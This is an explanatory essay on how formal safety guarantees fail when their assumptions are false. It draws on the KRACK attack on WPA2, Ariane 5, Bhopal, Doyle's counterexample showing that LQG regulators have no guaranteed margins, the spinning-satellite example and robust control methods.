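# What formal safety guarantees are worth when their assumptions fail unnoticed

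## What a formal guarantee says and how its assumptions can fail

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will avoid a particular harm if certain assumptions about the system and its surroundings are true. Engineers use such proofs for aircraft controls, encryption, operating systems, and the distance an automated car keeps from the car ahead. Some researchers want them for artificial intelligence. They all have the form "if A, then P", where A is the set of assumptions and P is the property the designer wants to keep true, for instance that an eavesdropper cannot read a message.

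A guarantee can fail in practice even when its proof is correct. If the assumption A is false, the theorem is still true but does not apply to the system in use. Checking the proof again, even by computer, does not make A true.

WPA2, a protocol that protects Wi-Fi networks, starts with a handshake in which a device and a router agree on a secret key. In 2005 He, Sundararajan, Datta, Derek and Mitchell proved that the handshake produces a strong secret key even when an attacker tampers with the messages and replays them. Other cryptographers proved that the encryption that follows is secure, provided that its nonces (numbers meant for a single use with a given key) never repeat. According to the blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the handshake proof seems to be correct, and the encryption proofs hold on their stated condition. The KRACK attacks of 2017 broke that condition by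 replaying a handshake message, which could make a device reinstall a key it was already using and reset its nonce counter. The handshake proof did not cover the counter, and the encryption proofs assumed that it would not reset while the same key was in use. Nobody noticed this gap for more than a decade. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first formal model detailed enough to detect the attacks, and the first argument that the patched protocol is as secure as its designers claim.

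### Feedback and margins

The assumption that nonces never repeat is either true or false, but many engineering assumptions are true only to some degree. Control engineers have terms for how wrong an assumption can be before the guarantee no longer holds. These terms build on the concept of feedback, which Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, define as two or more systems influencing each other.

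Someone adjusting a shower is part of a feedback loop. They feel cold water, turn the tap towards hot, feel warmer water a few seconds later, and adjust the tap again. The tap, boiler and pipes are the plant, the real system under control. To automate the job, a designer would write down one mathematical description of the plant, perhaps that a quarter-turn of the tap warms the water by ten degrees after three seconds. This description is the nominal model, and anything the designer proves applies directly only to this model. The loop is stable if disturbances die away, as when someone runs a tap elsewhere in the house and the shower's temperature jumps, then settles again. It is unstable if each correction overshoots by more than the last, so that the water swings between scalding and freezing.

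A shower's temperature control becomes unstable if the bather turns the tap too far for each degree of temperature error, or if the water takes too long to arrive. The gain margin is the factor by which this feedback loop's amplification can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees, where 360 degrees is one full swing from hot to cold and back.

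Åström and Murray work out the gain margin and the phase margin for a loop that multiplies a slow signal by three and passes it through three identical sluggish stages, in symbols L(s) = 3/(s + 1)³. Each stage delays and shrinks a swing, and both effects are stronger for faster swings. When one full swing takes about 3.6 seconds, each stage delays it by 60 degrees and halves it. The delays add up to 180 degrees, half a cycle, so a correction that should oppose the swing reinforces it instead. But the correction is only 3 × ½ × ½ × ½, or three-eighths, of the swing's original size, so the swing dies out. The amplification would have to grow by a factor of 8/3 before the swing could sustain itself, so the gain margin is 2.67. The phase margin is measured at a slower swing, the one that comes back at exactly its full size. That swing lags by 138.3 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of 41.7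 degrees, or about 0.7 seconds of extra delay at that speed.

Both figures are respectable. Åström and Murray give 2 to 5 as reasonable for a gain margin and 30 to 60 degrees for a phase margin. But a margin can shrink quickly. In a worked example from the software company MathWorks, doubling a loop's gain cuts its phase margin from about 45 degrees to 8.6. The loop is still stable, so a theorem that guaranteed only stability would still hold. However, the loop's oscillations now die away slowly, and a small further error would make it unstable.

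A loop with good margins can also behave badly. Another loop in Åström and Murray has a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70 degrees, yet it oscillates badly after a disturbance. Each margin measures how much either gain or phase can change while the other stays at its nominal value, but a real plant can differ from its model in both at once. This is partly why engineers state guarantees for whole sets of possible systems.

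A military specification for aircraft flight controls, quoted in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980), shows why designers need margins. It lists errors in the model and its data; changes in the plant from weather, manufacturing tolerances, ageing and wear; and mistakes in maintenance. Lehtomaki and colleagues add that any model is a reasonable approximation only for a certain range of inputs, and that engineers rarely state that range.

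### Ways for an assumption to fail

The specification's list mixes models that were wrong from the start with plants that drifted away from initially accurate models. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) makes the same distinction for safety assumptions in general, between those that are incorrect originally and those that become incorrect over time.

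The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 relied on an assumption that was false from the start. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) recount that the designers, leading physicists who knew the stakes, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Leveson reports a similar surprise with the Boeing 787, whose batteries were assumed to fail once in 10 million flight hours but failed twice in the first 52,000. That is nearly 400 times the assumed rate, although two events give only a rough estimate.

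An assumption that starts out true can later become false, as one did at the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, that released poisonous methyl isocyanate in 1984. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical at a safe temperature. Staff turned it off, most likely to save money, and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match. Leveson points out that raising the threshold removed any chance of an early warning.

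Other assumptions are not written down anywhere a reviewer would look. The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the navigation software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One of its routines converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that could overflow in such conversions. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep them in range. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number overflowed, and both the active navigation unit and its identical backup shut down.

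The project partners had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected, but the Board found no justification for this in the source code, and the volume of documentation hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The unit's specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory and listed no limits on the unit's use. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for identifying every implicit assumption in the code about values from the equipment and checking each against the equipment's limits. The Ariane assumption had also been true on the older rocket, so these categories overlap. An unwritten assumption is still a separate problem, because nobody can list it among the things to watch.

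American aviation rules treat failures that go unnoticed as a hazard in their own right. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for large aircraft, defines latent failures as those that are "not detected or annunciated when they occur". A latent failure may do no harm for years, but it becomes dangerous if a second failure occurs while everyone believes the first safeguard is working. The rule therefore makes manufacturers limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The equivalent for a formal guarantee is an undetected violation, in which an assumption is false and nothing in routine operation shows it.

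Ord and colleagues describe an unnoticed gap in a safety argument. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State ran for five years under a safety case that relied partly on the fact that natural cosmic-ray collisions had never destroyed the Earth or the Moon. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The corrected risk estimate was still below one in a trillion per year. Even if it had been higher, the collider would have run without incident until the day of a disaster.

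### What doubt about A does to the risk

When a proof or a calculation puts the chance of harm at some tiny number, that number is the chance of harm given A. The chance people care about also includes the cases where A is false:

P(harm) = P(harm given A) × P(A) + P(harm given not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues use this formula, the law of total probability, to argue that allowing for a possible flaw in an argument can raise the estimated risk far above the argument's own figure. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening when the argument is flawed, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

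The same thing happens to a guarantee. If the proved risk is one in a million, the chance that A is false is 1%, and the chance of harm if A is false is 10%, then the first term is 0.000001 × 0.99, or just under one in a million, and the second is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The total is about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the case the proof does not cover. A better proof that lowered the risk given A to one in a billion would leave the total almost unchanged. Halving either the chance that A is false or the chance of harm if it is would nearly halve the total. One would have to be 99.999% sure of A for the proved risk to make up half of the total.

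Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, a flawed argument may overstate the danger as easily as understate it. But when the computed figure is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They think an argument can be good enough even though some doubt always remains, because a second, independent argument reduces that doubt. They credit the safety analysis of CERN's Large Hadron Collider with reducing doubt in this way. According to that analysis, any black holes would decay. Any that did not decay would be unable to shed their electric charge, and even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

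The CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of that analysis, was unpersuaded. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that he had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. In Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, he complains that he could apply Ord's one-in-a-thousand doubt to everything. Ord replied that his analysis is only for experiments that put humanity's existence at risk. That reply settles when the analysis is worth doing, but not how to estimate the chance of harm if there is a flaw. Mangano has a point about black holes, where any such estimate is close to a guess. His complaint is much weaker for an aircraft whose real dynamics differ from its model, because it is well known how a false assumption there can lead to a crash.

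P(A) has to be estimated separately, because the formula doesn't provide it and the proof assumes A. Ord and colleagues split the question into whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. A computer-checked proof can make the last of these nearly certain, but it gives no further assurance about the other two. To estimate roughly how often arguments fail, they use retractions of biomedical papers. One statistical model estimates that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, though retraction rates in biology are weak evidence of how often safety arguments for flight controllers are flawed.

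Leveson doubts that such numbers are worth having, because many of the errors that lead to accidents are not random and so have no frequency to estimate. Leveson would ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. If it could, someone should guard against that failure and keep checking the assumption. This approach is probably more useful to an engineer running a particular system, while the formula shows more clearly how little reassurance to take from a very small proved risk.

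Both habits belong in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A guarantee can be part of the evidence, but the case must also give grounds for believing A. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) adds that an automated vehicle must keep checking on the road whether the assumptions behind its validation still hold. When one of them turns out to be false, the questions are which assumption it was, how far it was from the truth, who could have noticed, and what use the guarantee still had.

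## The optimal controller with no guaranteed safety margin

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is a method of designing feedback controllers that are provably optimal, meaning that no other controller does better on average. The proof assumes that the nominal model describes the plant exactly. In the 1970s, control engineers found that an LQG controller can be optimal for its model and still become unstable when the real plant's gain is about 1% higher than the modelled one.

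### How the method works

The designer first writes linear equations for how the plant's state changes. The state is the list of quantities needed to predict what the plant will do next, such as an aircraft's pitch rate and angle of attack. The equations also include random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and random sensor errors. LQG treats both as Gaussian white noise, meaning that their values follow a bell curve and that the value at one instant doesn't help predict the next.

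The designer next defines a quantity to minimise, which is a weighted sum of the squares of unwanted deviations and the squares of the control effort, and chooses the weights. *The Stochastic Control of the F-8C Aircraft*, a 1975 conference paper by Athans, Greene and colleagues, describes such a choice for a NASA test aircraft. They decided that a vertical acceleration of 6g would justify moving the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the aircraft, at its top rate of about 25 degrees per second, and they set the weights to match.

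If sensors could measure every state, the optimal controller would multiply each state by a fixed number, add up the results and apply the sum with its sign reversed. Engineers call this the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, and find the numbers by solving a standard matrix equation.

Sensors rarely measure every state, so LQG adds a Kalman filter, a program that estimates the missing ones. The filter runs a copy of the nominal model alongside the plant, feeds the copy the same control signal, and compares the measurement it predicts with the real one. The filter then corrects its estimate in proportion to the difference. The correction is stronger when the designer has specified larger disturbances or more accurate sensors. The controller then applies the LQR rule to the estimates as if they were the true states.

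A theorem called the separation principle shows that joining two separately designed halves gives the controller with the lowest average cost among all those that use the same measurements. The theorem assumes that the plant is linear, the numbers in the model are right, and the noise has the stated intensity. The loop is also stable on the nominal model.

### Two disappointing studies

Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall that theorists who had expected a great deal of LQG began applying it to realistic problems around 1975. One classified study produced an LQG controller for a Trident submarine, which made the submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations with moderately rough seas. The public account rests on comments by Michael Athans of MIT, a consultant on the study and a leading proponent of LQG. Lehtomaki and colleagues, including Athans,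 describe what seems to be the same work on automatic depth-keeping and explain the failure. One of the two actuators saturated, meaning it reached its limit, and the loop became unstable.

The other study concerned NASA's F-8C, an aircraft that behaved so differently at different speeds and altitudes that no single controller would work. The MIT team therefore designed an LQG controller for each flight condition and blended the controllers' commands according to how probable each condition seemed. The team's two sources for the numbers in the aircraft's equations, wind tunnel tests and a NASA simulation, disagreed. Athans and colleagues admitted that the scheme violated "a multitude of theoretical assumptions" but called its overall performance in simulation very good. Two years later, however, another paper from the project reported theoretical weaknesses and a need for "common sense pragmatic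 techniques" to modify the design.

Safonov and Fan read that wording as a euphemism and blame both disappointments on neglect of stability margins. They made this diagnosis in hindsight, and one of them took part in the work that followed. It fits the submarine better than the aircraft, because the published record shows that the aircraft's scheme was complicated and had several weak points.

In 1971 Athans himself said the most pressing need was to deal with modelling inaccuracy, and Rosenbrock and McMorran objected that LQG did nothing to ensure an adequate stability margin when loop gains changed. Few people acted on these warnings. According to Safonov and Fan, most textbooks since the 1950s had treated the phase margin as little more than an aid for estimating how a loop would respond, and by 1975 most doctoral students in control no longer studied the classical methods that would have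 exposed a fragile design.

### Margins with full measurement

The first results after the two studies were reassuring. In 1975 Athans's student P. K. Wong proved that an LQR loop stays stable if the gain in its control channels falls by up to half or rises by any amount, even if the gains in all the channels change at once. A year later Safonov and Athans proved that it also tolerates phase changes of up to 60 degrees in every channel.

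For a loop with one input, both figures follow from an inequality that Rudolf Kalman published in 1964. A point in a plane can represent what one trip round the loop does to an oscillation. The point's distance from the origin shows how much the oscillation has grown or shrunk, and its angle shows how far the oscillation has shifted in phase. If the point lands on −1, the oscillation sustains itself and the loop is on the verge of instability. Kalman showed that in an LQR loop the point is always at least a distance of 1 from −1.

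When a swing comes back at exactly its full size, its point, like −1, is at distance 1 from the origin. At the closest permitted position to −1, the origin, −1 and the point form an equilateral triangle, so the phase margin is at least 60 degrees. A point on the negative part of the horizontal axis must lie at −2 or beyond. The gain would have to fall by at least half to bring it to −1, and raising the gain only moves it further away.

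These guarantees hold for a whole range of plants, but they have conditions. When there are several inputs, the cost function must penalise each input separately. Lehtomaki and colleagues constructed an LQR whose cost function mixed two inputs and whose gain margin could be made arbitrarily small. The guarantee also covers gains only down to half the nominal value. Once an actuator saturates, its gain for further commands is effectively zero, so the guarantee would not have covered the submarine. Wong and Athans proposed a different way of computing the feedback that tolerates the complete loss of a channel, but only for plants that are stable without control.

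The biggest condition is that the controller has access to every state. Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that this can never be exactly true and is often too expensive to approximate. They also show that when a Kalman filter supplies the states, the LQR guarantees carry over to the resulting LQG loop if the model inside the filter changes whenever the plant does. The old margins therefore still apply if somebody notices that an actuator has weakened and updates the filter, but there is no general guarantee if the change goes unnoticed.

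### Doyle's counterexample

The entire abstract of *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) reads "There are none." John Doyle wrote the note for Honeywell, and it takes less than two pages to prove that these regulators have no guaranteed margins.

His plant has two states, x₁ and x₂, one control input u, and one sensor, which measures only x₁:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

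measurement = x₁ + v

Without control, both states grow exponentially. The disturbance w acts on both and has intensity σ, while the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q gives deviations more weight relative to control effort.

In the optimal design, the control is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter multiplies the difference between the measured and predicted x₁ by d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and uses the result to correct both estimates equally.

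Now suppose that the actuator delivers m times the commanded control. The nominal value is m = 1, and the filter's copy of the model keeps using 1 whatever the real value is. Plant and filter together have four changing quantities, so the loop's stability depends on the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial. For the loop to be stable, every coefficient of that polynomial must be positive. Only two of them depend on m:

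d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

1 + (1 − m)df

Take q = σ = 60. The square roots are then both 8, so f = d = 10 and df = 100. The first coefficient becomes 16 + 200(m − 1), which is positive only if m is above 0.92. The second becomes 1 + 100(1 − m), which is positive only if m is below 1.01. An actuator that pushes more than 1% harder than specified therefore makes the loop unstable.

Positive coefficients are necessary for stability but not sufficient, so the true range can be narrower than 0.92 to 1.01. A complete stability test (the Routh–Hurwitz criterion) leaves the upper limit unchanged and raises the lower one to about 0.93. On the same plant with the same f, a controller that could measure both states would be stable for every m above 0.2, and so would the LQG controller if its filter had the correct m.

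The instability just above the limit is also slow, so a short simulation could easily fail to show it. At m = 1.02, a deviation takes about 16 time units to double, compared with less than one in the uncontrolled plant.

The upper limit is 1 + 1/(df), so larger values of q and σ push it towards 1 and can make the margin as small as one likes. Doyle adds that "modern control folklore" often recommended these same changes, a lower weight on control effort and a higher assumed disturbance, to make a loop less sensitive, but in this example they make it more sensitive. He also states that it is easy to construct stable plants with vanishing margins, though the note does not include one.

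### Is the example unusual?

LQG's defenders have not disputed the algebra behind the counterexample. Ursu and Toader accept that LQG cannot guarantee any stability margin, but argue that this does not compromise the whole theory. Lehtomaki and colleagues call the counterexample extreme. A common reply is that a competent engineer would avoid the problem by choosing sensible weights.

Sigurd Skogestad, a control engineer in Norway, examined that reply more recently in a letter to Doyle. He wrote that LQG is now used almost everywhere in a repackaged form, yet people rarely mention its robustness problems. He recomputed the example to find out whether the problems had "disappeared" because reasonable weights avoid them. The table gives some of his results, all with q = 1. The last row is for a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which responds to the error, its accumulated total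 and its rate of change.

| Design | Lowest stable gain | Highest stable gain | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | 0.47 | no limit | 61.8° |
| LQG, Doyle's noise, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 9.0° |
| LQG, Doyle's noise, σ = 10¹² | 0.90 | 1.0000002 | 18.4° |
| LQG, noise on x₂ only, σ = 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 9.2° |
| LQG, noise on x₂ only, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 | 6.05 | 51.1° |
| LQG, noise on x₂ only, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 | 61.4° |
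| PID | 0.33 | no limit | 46.1° |

The loop is still fragile with moderate weights, q = σ = 1. Skogestad was more shocked that no choice of q and σ fixes this. Even as both approach zero, f and d only fall to 4, so the upper limit never exceeds 1 + 1/16, or 1.0625. His letter gives 0.875 for the lower limit in that case, but that figure comes from the first coefficient alone, and the complete test gives about 0.92.

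Changing the description of the noise helps. Skogestad thought the example was odd because a single disturbance hits both states at once. He replaced it with a very large disturbance that enters only where the control enters, at x₂, and the margins returned almost to those of the LQR. An actuator error affects the plant in the same way as a disturbance at x₂, so a filter designed for large disturbances there corrects for it quickly. In Doyle's version, the filter corrects both state estimates equally, which is wrong for an error that enters at only one state.

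This supports the defenders only in part. At σ = 1, the more ordinary noise gives margins nearly as bad as Doyle's. The margins recover only when σ is a million or more, and by then σ is a tuning parameter that no longer describes the real disturbances. Doyle had suggested such fictitious noise at the end of his note, and engineers developed the idea into a procedure called loop transfer recovery. The original proof then no longer applies, because a filter designed for invented noise is not optimal for the real noise. Lehtomaki and colleagues add that the procedure is certain to work only for minimum-phase plants, which roughly means plants that do not initially respond in the wrong direction.

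Skilled tuning can succeed outside that class too. A control textbook had shown LQG performing poorly on a plant that does start off in the wrong direction. Carl-Fredrik Lindberg of Uppsala University objected and produced an LQG design that responded well, partly by making the filter slightly faster than the regulator. *You are not fair with LQG!*, a note that accompanies the book, concedes that he was right. But Lindberg knew that the first design was poor, and he could not have learned this from the optimality proof, which applies equally to good and bad choices of weights.

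It is harder to say how often engineers end up with a fragile design. Skogestad did not know, so he asked Doyle. Lehtomaki and colleagues call the counterexample extreme, but they reproduce a design from the published literature with a phase margin below 10 degrees, and they warn that such controllers can look quite reasonable in plots of their response over time. At least one real designer had therefore missed the problem. The PID result also suggests that the plant itself does not cause the fragility, since a much simpler controller handles it with ample margin.

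Skogestad also complains about proofs. The repackaged LQG he had in mind is model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly plans the best sequence of future control moves, applies the first one and plans again. Reviewers of his papers would object that his control schemes lacked a stability proof and that model predictive control had one. He would answer that most such proofs assume perfect measurement of every state. The reviewers would suggest adding an estimator, and he would cite Doyle's counterexample, which often ended the argument. His answer shows that the reviewers were relying, without noticing, on a theorem whose assumption was false for the plants in question, though it does not show that model predictive control is fragile in practice.

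Even the full-measurement guarantee is weaker than it sounds. When Skogestad raised q from 1 to 1,000 in the LQR design, the phase margin improved from 61.8 to 86.6 degrees, but the extra delay that the loop could bear fell from 0.27 to 0.045 time units. The loop had become much faster, and a given delay uses up more degrees of phase in a faster loop. LQG's proponents had once cited the LQR guarantees as evidence of inherent robustness, but Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, judged them "of no practical value". By then he thought the notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly", and the field had moved on to robust control theory, in which the designer specifies in advance the set of plants that a controller must handle.

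That verdict is too harsh on the LQR theorem, which is true and covers a wide range of errors when its conditions hold, but it is fair to the way people used the theorem, as a reason for confidence in a different controller that had lost the property. The practical remedy is to check each design, which takes little effort. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) tells students that these methods produce a controller very easily and that they should spend the time saved verifying that it is a good one. Doyle had reached the same conclusion in 1978, writing that LQG designers, like their more classical colleagues, are "obliged to test their margins for each specific design".

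## Two control loops that are each safe alone and unstable together

Doyle's advice to test the margins of every design doesn't specify which errors to test for. In the 1970s, engineers usually varied one loop at a time. The military specification for flight controls required this. In the passage Lehtomaki and colleagues quote, every gain and phase stays at its nominal value "except for the path under investigation". Soon after his note on LQG, Doyle published a small example of a system that passes this test perfectly but becomes unstable when two gains are each wrong by 10%.

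The example is a cylinder, such as a simple satellite, that spins about its own axis at a steady rate a. Two torques, u₁ and u₂, control its rates of rotation, x₁ and x₂, about the other two axes. Because the body spins, each of these rotations feeds into the other, as in a gyroscope:

rate of change of x₁ = ax₂ + u₁

rate of change of x₂ = −ax₁ + u₂

The two measurements, x₁ + ax₂ and x₂ − ax₁, also mix the rates. The controller feeds each measurement straight back to its own torque with the sign reversed. Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005) work through the case a = 10 in *Multivariable Feedback Control*. In the nominal model, the terms in a cancel, and each rate decays independently of the other, shrinking by nearly two-thirds in one time unit.

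MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite* tests this system one loop at a time. Each loop has an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 90 degrees, which is better than the 60 degrees that LQR guarantees.

Now suppose that the actuators deliver 1 + e₁ and 1 + e₂ times the commanded torques. Stability then depends on the polynomial

s² + (2 + e₁ + e₂)s + 1 + e₁ + e₂ + (a² + 1)e₁e₂

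The system is stable exactly when the coefficient of s and the constant term are both positive. If only one gain is wrong, the constant term is 1 plus that error, so the system stays stable however much that gain increases. If one gain is 10% too low and the other 10% too high, the two errors cancel when added, but the term containing their product is 101 × (−0.01), or −1.01. This makes the constant term −0.01, and the system is unstable. When the errors are equal and opposite, the system is stable only if each is smaller than 1/√101, about 9.95%.

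The equations with the errors included show where the instability comes from:

rate of change of x₁ = −(1 + e₁)x₁ − ae₁x₂

rate of change of x₂ = −(1 + e₂)x₂ + ae₂x₁

An error in u₁ alone makes the cancellation there inexact, so x₂ affects x₁. Because x₁ still doesn't affect x₂, a disturbance can't circulate between them. It can circulate when both actuators are wrong. With errors of −10% and +10%, each rate feeds the other with a coefficient of 1, while the damping coefficients are 0.9 and 1.1. The system is unstable because the product of the damping coefficients, 0.99, is less than the product of the coupling coefficients, 1. If both gains are 10% too high, one of the couplings changes sign, so the circulating feedback opposes the disturbance and the system stays stable.

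Just past the limit, deviations grow slowly. At 10% a deviation takes about 140 time units to double, but at 20% it takes 0.7.

Errors in several loops at once are normal. Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that the main uncertainty in flight control is how strongly the control surfaces act. This changes with speed and altitude, so it affects every loop together. Safonov and Fan quote a 1971 warning by Rosenbrock and McMorran about loop gains changing "in all combinations".

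Trying every combination of gains would not be enough either. Lehtomaki and colleagues describe another plant with two loops, in which the second input also acts on the first loop's state. It stays stable for any positive gains in the two channels. But if the second input acts on the first loop 50 times as strongly as on its own loop, the system becomes unstable when just over 8% of the first command leaks into the second channel with its sign reversed.

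The infinite gain margin of the spinning body was therefore correct, but only for errors confined to one loop. Sensor errors shrink the tolerance further. According to *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020), it falls by about half if the two measurements can be wrong as well as the two torques. Each measurement goes straight to an actuator, so the two errors in a channel multiply. The same controller on the same body has all of these gain margins, and none of them means anything until someone names the errors it covers:

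| Gain errors covered | What the loop tolerates |
|---|---|
| One actuator only | Any increase, and any decrease short of 100% |
| Both actuators, always by the same factor | Any increase, and any decrease short of 100% |
| Both actuators, independently | Just under 10% |
| Both actuators and both sensors, independently | About 5% |

### Naming the set

Robust control starts by writing the set down. An uncertainty class is an explicit set of possible plants around the nominal model, and the guarantee has to hold for every plant in it. The usual form for a plant with one input is

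true plant = nominal plant × (1 + WΔ), where the size of Δ is at most 1 at every frequency

Engineers call this multiplicative uncertainty. The designer chooses W, the largest relative error to allow for at each frequency. Δ is unknown and can be any stable system that never amplifies an oscillation. If W is 0.2 for slow oscillations, the real plant's response to them may differ from the model's by up to 20% in strength, by up to about 11.5 degrees in phase, or by some mixture of the two.

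LQG has no such term, so its users could allow for model error only by pretending there was more noise. Skogestad and Postlethwaite explain why this doesn't work. Noise in the design model is independent of the control signal, so it can't make a linear loop unstable, however large it is. The effect of a model error depends on the control signal and feeds back through the loop.

To choose W, the designer compares the nominal model with a set of plants that might be the real one. In one textbook example, the designer knows only that a plant's gain, delay and time constant (a measure of how slowly it responds) each lie between 2 and 3. The nominal model leaves out the delay and uses 2.5 for the other two. Taking the values 2, 2.5 and 3 for each quantity gives 27 plants. At every frequency, the designer calculates the difference between each plant's response and the model's, as a fraction of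 the model's response, and W must lie above all 27 of the resulting curves. The same procedure works with responses measured on real equipment under different conditions.

In this example W rises from 0.2 for slow swings to 2.5 for fast ones. Skogestad and Postlethwaite first tried a simple formula that had the right value at both ends but dipped slightly below the curves in between. The class therefore left out some possible plants, and they added a correction. They also warn that the worst plant may lie between the sampled values. Mistakes like these are easy to miss later, because a proof for a class that is slightly too small looks the same as a proof for the right one.

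W usually grows with frequency because of unmodelled dynamics, which are the parts of the plant's behaviour, usually fast, that the nominal model leaves out. If the model omits a delay of up to T seconds, the error reaches 100% at a frequency of about 1/T radians per second and 200% at π/T. Skogestad and Postlethwaite say that the uncertainty of any real plant exceeds 100% at some frequency. Above that frequency, the class includes plants that do not respond to the input at all, so tight control is impossible there.

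### The small-gain theorem

An uncertainty class contains infinitely many plants, so nobody can test them one by one. The small-gain theorem covers them all at once. If two stable systems feed each other in a loop, and the product g of their largest possible amplifications is less than 1, the loop is stable. A disturbance of size 1 has size at most g after one trip around the loop, at most g² after two, and so on. These sizes add up to at most 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), so the disturbance dies out.

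The theorem dates from the 1960s, and Safonov and Fan remember that as late as 1975 control engineers regarded it as an "exotic plaything" for specialists in nonlinear systems. To apply it to a model error, the designer treats Δ as one of the two systems and the rest of the loop as the other. Between Δ's output and its input, the rest of the loop amounts to W times T, where T is the closed-loop response, which measures how strongly an oscillation added at the actuators comes back in the controller's commands. The loop is therefore stable for the whole class if W times the size of T is below 1 at every frequency. The loop tolerates only small errors at frequencies where T is large.

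For the spinning body, the size of T at frequency ω is √(1 + a²)/√(1 + ω²). This is the largest amplification over all ways of dividing an oscillation between the two torques. It peaks for very slow swings at √101, or about 10.05. Any errors smaller than 1/10.05, or 0.0995, are therefore safe, which is the same limit the polynomial gave. The theorem also covers errors the polynomial left out, such as phase shifts and leaks from one channel to the other. By the theorem, the tolerance falls as the spin rate rises, to about 7.7% at a = 13.

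The two answers won't always agree this closely, because the theorem doesn't account for phase. A loop can amplify a swing a thousandfold and still be stable if the returning swing opposes the original. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give the example of the loop k/(s + ε), which is stable for every positive k, although the theorem guarantees stability only when k is below ε.

The theorem originally gave a condition that was sufficient for stability but might be much stricter than necessary. Doyle describes how robust control dealt with this. If Δ can have any phase, some Δ in the class always has the worst one, so whenever the condition fails, the class contains a plant that makes the loop unstable. The test is therefore exact for that class, and all the remaining conservatism comes from the choice of class.

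### Using knowledge of where errors occur

The plain small-gain test allows for errors that spill from one channel into another. Engineers often know that some of these errors can't happen. For example, if two valves have separate motors, a fault in one doesn't open the other. The structured singular value, written μ, uses this knowledge. Doyle introduced it in 1982, and Safonov published its reciprocal in the same journal issue.

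At a given frequency, μ is 1 divided by the size of the smallest error of the permitted form that would bring the loop to the edge of instability. If μ is 3, for example, that error has size one-third. When the designer has scaled the errors so that the largest allowed has size 1, the loop is stable for every allowed error exactly when μ is below 1 at every frequency.

An example from Skogestad and Postlethwaite shows how μ depends on whether errors can cross between channels. The part of the loop outside the errors turns two signals p and q into 2p + 2q and −p − q. If the errors d₁ and d₂ stay in their own channels, the loop reaches the edge of instability when 2d₁ − d₂ = 1. The smallest errors that satisfy this are d₁ = 1/3 and d₂ = −1/3, so μ, the reciprocal of their size, is 3. If the errors can also cross between channels, a combined error of size 0.316 is enough to reach that edge,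 and μ is 3.16.

The gap is only 5% there, but in the same book's example of a distillation column (a tower that separates liquids by boiling), it determines whether the controller passes. The error in each of the column's two inputs can be 20% for slow changes, growing to 100% at about one radian per minute. The controller fails the plain test over a wide range of frequencies but passes the μ test at every frequency. An engineer using only the plain test would have rejected a controller that was safe for the errors the valves could produce.

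Knowing that each error stays in its own channel makes no difference for the spinning body, because two separate gain errors are already the worst case. μ is about 10, like the peak of T. Knowing that both gains are always wrong by the same real factor helps much more, because the loop then tolerates errors of up to 100%.

An engineer might believe this because the two actuators share a power supply. If one motor wears faster than the other, the true tolerance is about 10%, and the calculation would not show it. Any structure an engineer builds into μ is therefore another assumption of the guarantee.

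### What a class costs and what it leaves out

The spinning body needs a different controller, and MathWorks' *Robust Controller for Spinning Satellite* specifies the possible errors before designing one. The spin rate can range from 7 to 13, and gain and phase errors can occur at both inputs and both outputs. The target is a gain margin of at least 2 decibels, or about 26%. Software then searches for a controller that is robust across this whole range of spin rates and errors.

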